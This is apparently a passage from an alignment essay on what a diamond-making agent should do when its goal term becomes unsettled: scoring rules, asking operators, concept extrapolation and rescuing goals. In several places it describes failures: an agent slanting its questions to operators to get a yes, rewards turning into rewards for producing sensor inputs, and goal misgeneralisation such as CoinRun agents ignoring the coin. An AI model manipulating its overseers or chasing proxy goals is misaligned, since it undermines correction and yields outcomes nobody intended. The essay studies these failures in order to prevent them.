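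ARC chose the Game of Life because it's much simpler than real physics, and expects the approach to work equally well for finding a strawberry in a model of quantum field theory. It also hopes to apply the ideas to messier AI systems. For the diamond agent, the designers would need only cases where they trust the sensors, and wouldn't have to judge any successful deceptions. But they would need an explanation of how an unreadable model makes its predictions, which is close to what they lacked when they decided to train a function. The test could also raise false alarms. If all the trusted cases involved mined stones, a real diamond from a press would reach the vault by a different route, and the reviewer would have to find out whether the unfamiliar explanation meant tampering or a new source of diamond.

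## Scenarios in which the goal term is unsettled

More information settles some doubts about whether a stone counts, but not all. Once a reviewer learns that an unfamiliar diamond came from a press, the doubt ends, because everyone agrees that such a stone counts. But a judge could know everything about a carbon-14 stone and still be unable to say whether it is what the designers wanted. The procedure leaves such cases to its last step, a rule for unsettled scenarios. Which rule is sensible depends partly on why the judge has no answer.

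### Why the judge may have no answer

Some terms are vague. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) gives the example of "tall", which refers to a single property but has no exact height at which it begins to apply. "Diamond" is vague too. Manufacturers coat cutting tools with hard carbon films in which some atoms have four neighbours and others three, in no regular pattern. A film with 5% four-neighbour atoms is clearly not diamond, but nobody has fixed the percentage at which a film would count as diamond.

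A concept can also split in two. Arbital gives the example of people who value warmth and have always counted both the "heat" of chilli peppers and the heat of a fireplace as warmth. Scientists then discover that a fire is hot because its particles move fast, whereas a chilli contains a chemical that triggers the nerves that detect heat. Stuart Armstrong makes a similar point about temperature in episode 18 of AXRP (2022), a podcast on AI safety research. The everyday idea has two descendants, the quantity that physicists define from energy and entropy, and the feeling of hot and cold that neuroscientists study. Other concepts have only one descendant. For example, Armstrong doesn't think there were really several ways to carry inertial mass over into relativity.

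In other cases, the people who used a word never considered the kind of thing in question. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann called this feature "open texture". In 1945 he asked what we would say about a substance that passed every chemical test for gold but gave off a new kind of radiation. Carbon-14 is much like Waismann's gold, since it behaves chemically like ordinary carbon but is radioactive. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart later applied the idea to law, describing a legal concept as having a "core of settled meaning" and a "penumbra of doubt" around it. *Metis AI* (2026) takes up this description.

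Whether a chimpanzee counts as a "person" is similarly unsettled. Arbital supposes that zoologists know all the relevant facts. A chimpanzee has a smaller frontal cortex than a human, can plan and feel empathy, and has no language in which phrases nest inside other phrases. People would still have to decide whether that combination of traits is what they care about in a person.

Technology can unsettle the meaning of a word that used to work well. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, point out that people once defined death as the heart stopping, which always came with permanent unresponsiveness and decay. A police AI with that definition would arrest heart surgeons for the "deaths" of their transplant patients. Most people now define death as the loss of brain function, and the definition would have to change again if doctors learned to rebuild brains.

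Finally, a term may refer to nothing. Pärnpuu gives the example of an agent whose goal is to find a person's sister, when the person has no sister. He also imagines a medieval engineer who believes that witches cause disease and builds a machine to eradicate witches. When the machine learns about bacteria, it has no bridge law to connect witches to bacteria.

### Missing facts, unfinished reasoning and real gaps

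In Chalmers's framework a sentence can be true, false or indeterminate at a scenario. If "this stone is a diamond" is indeterminate, then so is "this stone is not a diamond". The function E, which gives the extension of the goal term, therefore has to sort stones into diamonds, non-diamonds and indeterminate cases.

Chalmers notes that if reasoning alone shows a sentence to be indeterminate, its negation is indeterminate too, so nobody can know the negation. A test that counts a sentence as possible whenever nobody can know its negation would therefore accept the indeterminate sentence. To avoid this, he counts a sentence as possible only if reasoning can't show that it is either false or indeterminate. A programmer could make the same mistake by telling the agent to count every stone that isn't known to be something other than diamond, since the agent would then count the carbon films.

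Chalmers lists several kinds of truth that a reasoner might not be able to work out from PQTI, his and Jackson's four-part base, including truths about vague borders, deep mathematical truths and perhaps moral truths. He gives three possible responses to such cases: accept that the sentence has no definite truth-value, idealise the reasoner further, or add to the base. Designers can find out which response fits by trying them in sequence, though this test is a reconstruction.

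1. **Add facts.** A judge who hears only that a solid is carbon with four bonds per atom may hesitate, and then say "diamond" after learning that its weight is normal and that it isn't radioactive. The description was too thin, so the designers enlarge the base.
2. **Allow more time.** A judge who receives the positions of 10,000 atoms may have no idea what they form, but will know after a day of counting neighbours. The designers record "no verdict yet" and let the reasoning continue.
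3. **Accept the gap.** If neither step helps, and well-informed judges say that it could go either way, the designers record the case as indeterminate.

Giving the judge enough facts takes priority over giving it more time to think, because thought cannot supply a fact that the description omits. The missing fact may be about the designers. If the base description records that they wanted the stones for jewellery, the judge will probably reject radioactive ones, and carbon-14 no longer needs a special rule.

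The third result is never quite certain, since the designers may have overlooked a fact that would decide the matter. According to the epistemic theory of vagueness, there is always such a fact, so an exact percentage separates diamond films from other films, but nobody can find out what it is. Chalmers thinks this theory is in tension with his own view that ideal reasoning from a limited base settles whatever is true.

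### 100 kg or 130 kg

Suppose the judge has declared carbon-14 indeterminate, and the agent has resources for only one of two plans. Plan A makes 100 kg of ordinary diamond. Plan B makes 130 kg of diamond from carbon-14. The designers could give the agent any of these rules (a credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, here the belief that carbon-14 counts):

| Rule | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
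|---|---|---|---|
| Count only clear cases | 100 | 0 | A |
| Count every admissible case | 100 | 130 | B |
| Weigh by credence, at 0.6 | 100 | 78 | A |
| Weigh by credence, at 0.9 | 100 | 117 | B |
| Ask the operators | 100 | 130 if they say yes, 0 if they say no | Depends on the answer |

Before choosing a rule, the designers should check whether they care how long the stones last. Because carbon-14 decays, plan B would have less than 100 kg left after roughly 2,200 years. A designer who wants diamonds that last forever would choose plan A even if carbon-14 counted fully. That preference belongs in v, the function that assigns a value to the extension, and can be included there without deciding what "diamond" means.

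**Only clear cases.** This rule protects the designers from getting tonnes of something they never meant, but it is cautious only when the agent is supposed to produce the thing. Suppose instead that the goal is to avoid harming persons, and that a fast plan harms 20 chimpanzees while a slow one harms nobody. If only clear persons count, both plans are rated harmless and the agent picks the fast one. For things the agent should avoid, the cautious rule is to count every admissible case. An agent that should help persons without harming any would then have to exclude chimpanzees from the persons it should help but include them among those it should not harm.

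The rule also gives no guidance if no case is clear. After a large enough change in physics, the judge might call every stone indeterminate. All plans would then score 0, and the agent would be indifferent between them, as AIXI-atomic was between quantum universes.

A rule that counts every admissible case as diamond gives the agent a reason to look for borderline cases. If the judge hasn't ruled out films in which 60% of atoms have four neighbours, and such film costs a tenth as much per kilogram as diamond, the agent will fill its warehouses with film instead of diamond.

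**Weighing by credence.** If p is the agent's credence that carbon-14 counts, plan B scores 130p, which is more than 100 when p is above 100/130, or about 0.77. The rule uses partial evidence, such as how judges have treated similar cases, and its choice changes only once as p rises.

One objection to the rule is that a credence has to be about some fact. An agent can be 60% sure that there is a diamond under a cloth because either there is one or there isn't. If the meaning of "diamond" doesn't settle whether carbon-14 counts, there is no fact for the agent to be 60% sure of. A defender of the rule might reply that there is a hidden fact, as the epistemic theory of vagueness holds, but nobody could ever discover it, so the agent would have little basis for choosing 0.6 over 0.9.

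It makes more sense to treat p as a forecast of what the operators would say if the agent asked them, since there will be a fact about that. Another option is to treat p as a fixed weight, so that the designers value a kilogram of carbon-14 diamond at 0.6 of a kilogram of ordinary diamond. Both versions give plan B the same score, but only an agent that is making a forecast has a reason to ask, because the operators' answer would not change a fixed weight.

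**Regret.** Designers who don't trust any value of p could use regret, which is how much worse a plan does than the best alternative. If carbon-14 counts, plan A falls 30 kg short of plan B. If it doesn't, plan B falls 100 kg short of plan A. The largest possible regret is therefore 30 kg for A and 100 kg for B, so an agent that minimizes it chooses A. The agent would switch to B if plan B made more than 200 kg. An agent with a credence of one half would switch at the same point, so in this example the two methods lead to the same choice, though regret doesn't require designers to specify a credence.

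Some evidence for using regret comes from a related problem, goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained agent keeps its skills in new situations but uses them for a goal that only resembled the intended one during training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that this can happen when training approximately maximises the average score, but not when training approximately minimises the largest expected regret. In experiments on grid-worlds (simple worlds of square cells), existing regret-based methods were more robust than the standard method, although they didn't always find the policy with the least regret. The designers in that setting know which goal they intended, so using regret to choose between readings of an unsettled term is a reconstruction that goes beyond the paper's results.

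### Asking the operators

Asking is most valuable when the agent can't predict the answer and the answer would change its plan. If the agent thinks a yes has probability 0.77, it expects about 100 kg from either plan without asking. If it asks first, it gets 130 kg after a yes and 100 kg after a no, or about 123 kg on average, so asking is worth about 23 kg of diamond. If the probability of a yes is 0.1, asking is worth 3 kg, and if the answer would take a year to arrive, the agent might do better to start on plan A.

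A goal like "be helpful and harmless" would produce far more questions than one about diamond. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) discusses data in which people or AI models use a list of principles to choose the better of two answers from a language model. Buyl and colleagues found that in a large share of cases the principles conflict or don't favour either answer. They also found disagreement where all the relevant principles favoured the same answer. Nobody had marked these cases as unsettled, so whoever labelled them decided, and the label doesn't show that there was a decision to make.

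Razeghi lists other responses to an unclear request, such as giving a tentative answer, refusing, or offering a more limited alternative. For the diamond agent, a limited alternative would be to make ordinary diamond while it waits.

The operators also have to be consistent. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that ambiguity enters both when people write a rule and when someone applies it, so careful drafting can't remove all of it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) recommends borrowing from the legal scholars Ronald Dworkin, who interprets law through principles, and Cass Sunstein, who reasons by analogy with earlier cases. The agent's designers could do both by recording a reason with each answer. If the operators reject carbon-14 because it's radioactive, carbon-13 still counts, because it is stable. If they reject carbon-14 because its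 atoms are too heavy, carbon-13 may be out as well.

To save time, the operators might let a language model answer for them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues warn that these models tend to settle on one meaning for a term that legitimately has several, which they call "ambiguity collapse". In 2023, for example, a school district in Iowa used ChatGPT to screen its library for books that depict "sex acts", instead of having people review each book. The model could turn an open question into a confident yes, and the agent would have no way to tell that the question was open. Whoever answers should at least have "undecided" as an option.

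If the operators answer yes, the agent's best possible score rises from 100 to 130, so the agent gains by wording the question to invite a yes. Earlier, the procedure prevented this kind of manipulation by tying the goal term to what the designers meant when they set the goal. That doesn't help here, because the designers had no view about carbon-14 at that time. The operators' answer is therefore a new decision.

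Armstrong discusses a version of this difficulty on AXRP. In many proposals for correctable agents, people replace the agent's old preferences with new ones. He says theorems predict trouble here, because the agent no longer behaves like a reasoner learning about a single goal. He would prefer to give the agent, from the start, a process for extending its values, so that its changes look in hindsight like learning. Such an agent would take feedback seriously only when it is reliable, and could discount an answer it had obtained with a slanted question. Somebody would still have to specify what makes feedback reliable.

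Like "programmer" earlier, "operator" is a word the agent may have to translate after a change of model before it can ask anyone. Arbital explains that if designers define the operators by what the agent's sensors receive, a reward for pleasing "the operators" may become a reward for producing certain inputs. If designers use a more general definition, so that the agent can still find the operators after someone replaces its webcam, the definition depends on the model again. Arbital suggests identifying the operators as the causes of the AI's code.

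Even a good translation leaves some cases unsettled. Suppose a company sells the agent, the people who wrote its code retire, and the new owner hires a contractor to run it. Several people might now count as operators. The agent was supposed to ask its operators about unsettled cases like this one, but it would first have to know who they are. The designers could avoid this regress by having the agent count only clear cases of the goal term whenever it has no clear operator to ask. It would then choose plan A.

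### Extending the concept to new cases

Armstrong's own approach is concept extrapolation, which means taking a concept or goal that people defined in a narrow setting and extending it safely to a wider one. It addresses a problem he calls "model splintering", in which features that always occurred together stop doing so and the old label no longer fits.

Franklin and colleagues describe a machine-learning program that researchers believed could detect a collapsed lung in medical images. It was instead detecting the chest drain that doctors use to treat one. In CoinRun, a simple platform game, agents learned to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agents ignored it and ran to the right.

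This is the problem of the two reporters again. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) extends it to goals in general, since training that can't distinguish two goals may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one in new situations. Researchers may be able to partly predict which goal an agent ends up with. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports on agents from over 100 training set-ups, each tested in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. It describes a method that predicts the agents' behaviour in those environments fairly well from how they were trained.

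The designers of the game knew that they meant the coin, so one question to them would have been enough, but the designers of the diamond agent have no ready answer about carbon-14. An agent can detect both situations by keeping several readings of its goal that agree on all the judged cases and noticing when they disagree on a new one.

Armstrong's team started with images, the simplest of which showed either a zero above a zero or a one above a one. A program could learn to classify them from the top digit, the bottom digit, or any one of hundreds of curves. Unlabelled images with a one above a zero show that the top and bottom digits can vary separately, so those are the two readings of the labels worth distinguishing. If the halves of single digits varied separately, other readings would matter. New observations therefore show which readings to compare, even without labels.

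For the diamond agent, "carbon with four bonds" and "carbon-12 with four bonds" are equivalent as long as its model has no neutrons. When it adopts a nuclear model, the two readings differ on carbon-14, and the agent could ask the operators about that case even if no one had foreseen it. Using Armstrong's method to find unsettled scenarios is a reconstruction, but the procedure needs a way to find them, since a judge can rule on unfamiliar cases only if the agent notices them.

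The number of possible readings is always enormous. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, points out that any concept could change its meaning when the record of Bitcoin transactions reaches a certain length. Armstrong would ignore a reading that flips for no apparent reason, unless something in people's behaviour suggests it. He suggests combining the remaining readings conservatively, for example by adding the logarithms of their scores. He describes this as a placeholder.

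On the narrow reading, plan B scores 0, and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so the agent will never choose plan B outright. If it can divide its resources between the plans, it still puts everything into A, because plan B produces too little extra to make up for the lower score on the narrow reading. If plan B could make 300 kg, the agent would put a quarter of its resources into it, producing 75 kg of each kind. That scores 75 out of a possible 100 on the narrow reading and 150 out of a possible 300 on the wide one. The sum of the logarithms is higher than for plan A alone, which scores 100 on both readings.

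The method breaks down when readings are directly opposed. If carbon-14 diamond is treasure under one reading and radioactive waste under another, no mixture satisfies both, and the waste reading may give negative scores, which have no ordinary logarithm. Armstrong concedes that conservative combination doesn't really work for strictly antagonistic values. He also mentions that a simpler response to difficult borderline cases is not to create them. The diamond agent can easily avoid making carbon-14 stones, but an agent whose goal concerns persons can't avoid borderline cases such as chimpanzees, which already exist.

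### Rescuing the goal or letting it lapse

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes that, by default, if X turns out to consist of Y, then Y inherits X's place in the utility function. Suppose people valued warmth for its own sake and physicists then showed that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Nobody gets a cosy feeling from picturing particles in motion, so some people might conclude that there is no real heat and that warm summers are worthless. According to the page, they should keep valuing warm summers and attach their feelings to the new picture. If the old concept of heat covered both chillies and fireplaces, both kinds inherit its value by default, though the discovery might also give people a reason to feel differently about one of them.

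The page suggests judging a rescue by asking what you would have grown up valuing if you had always known the truth and nobody had ever suggested it was a reason for despair. This test works well for the discovery of the nucleus, since children who learn about protons at school want diamonds as much as anyone did in 1900. It doesn't settle whether a carbon-14 stone would be a diamond, because most people today have never thought about that question, even though they grew up in a world where isotopes are known.

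Arbital presents this default as a norm and defends it by comparing three agents. The first knows it is confused about heat, the second has stopped caring about warmth, and the third values the motion of particles as people used to value warmth. The second and third are both consistent, and neither wants to change, so a desire for consistency alone gives the first agent no reason to become one rather than the other. To choose between them, the page can only appeal to the intuition that it isn't sensible to end up with a utility function that is zero everywhere. Designers therefore have to put the default in place before the agent's model changes, because an agent that has stopped caring about diamond won't see anything to repair.

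A rescue doesn't always lead to a single result either. *Science-informed normativity* (2022) gives a hypothetical example of two people with nearly the same values who both reject coercion and then come to think of the mind as a group of subagents. They have to decide whether it counts as coercion when one part of a mind uses guilt to control the others. One decides that only coercion of other people matters, while the other starts to object to inner coercion as well.

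When the goal term refers to nothing, there is a good case for letting the goal lapse. An agent asked to fetch someone's sister, when no sister exists, could bring back a cousin as the closest match, but that isn't what it was asked to do. The closest match to a witch would probably be a woman whose neighbours accused her of witchcraft, and transferring a goal about witches to her would be monstrous. On this view, the agent should stop because the world doesn't meet a condition the designers set.

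Arbital agrees that looking for the closest match can be absurd. Suppose people had come to believe that a fluid called caloric was what made warmth valuable. The page suggests that they return to the feeling they had before adopting the mistaken theory and carry that over, rather than start valuing electricity as the nearest thing to such a fluid. By the same reasoning, the medieval engineer wanted less disease, so the machine should fight bacteria. Someone who based morality on God's commands and then lost faith could likewise return to the moral feelings that came before the theory.

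A critic could object that the machine is now guessing at its designer's reasons, and that a powerful machine shouldn't replace its own goal on a guess. This seems a good reason to hand the decision back to the operators, but not to discard everything that rested on a mistake. Arbital points out that Christian belief in souls that God created equal and loved equally contributed to opposition to slavery. Few people who have stopped believing in souls would want to give up that opposition. Armstrong gives a related example, the American declaration that all men are created equal, which people later extended to votes for women although its authors had not intended this. Arbital leaves open which explicit moral beliefs a rescue should keep.

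Designers who want a goal to lapse when its term refers to nothing can't achieve this by having every plan score 0 in that case. If the agent gives even a one-in-a-million chance to a world with witches, it will keep hunting them, because that world determines which plan scores highest, as the worlds of basic atoms did for AIXI-atomic. The designers therefore need an explicit instruction, such as to stop and report when the probability that the term refers to anything falls below 1%.

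If an agent's goal is to eradicate smallpox, it has succeeded once "smallpox" applies to nothing. But if its goal is to hunt witches, "witch" already applied to nothing when the designers set the goal. To tell these cases apart, the agent should check what the term referred to when the goal was set, not what it refers to now.
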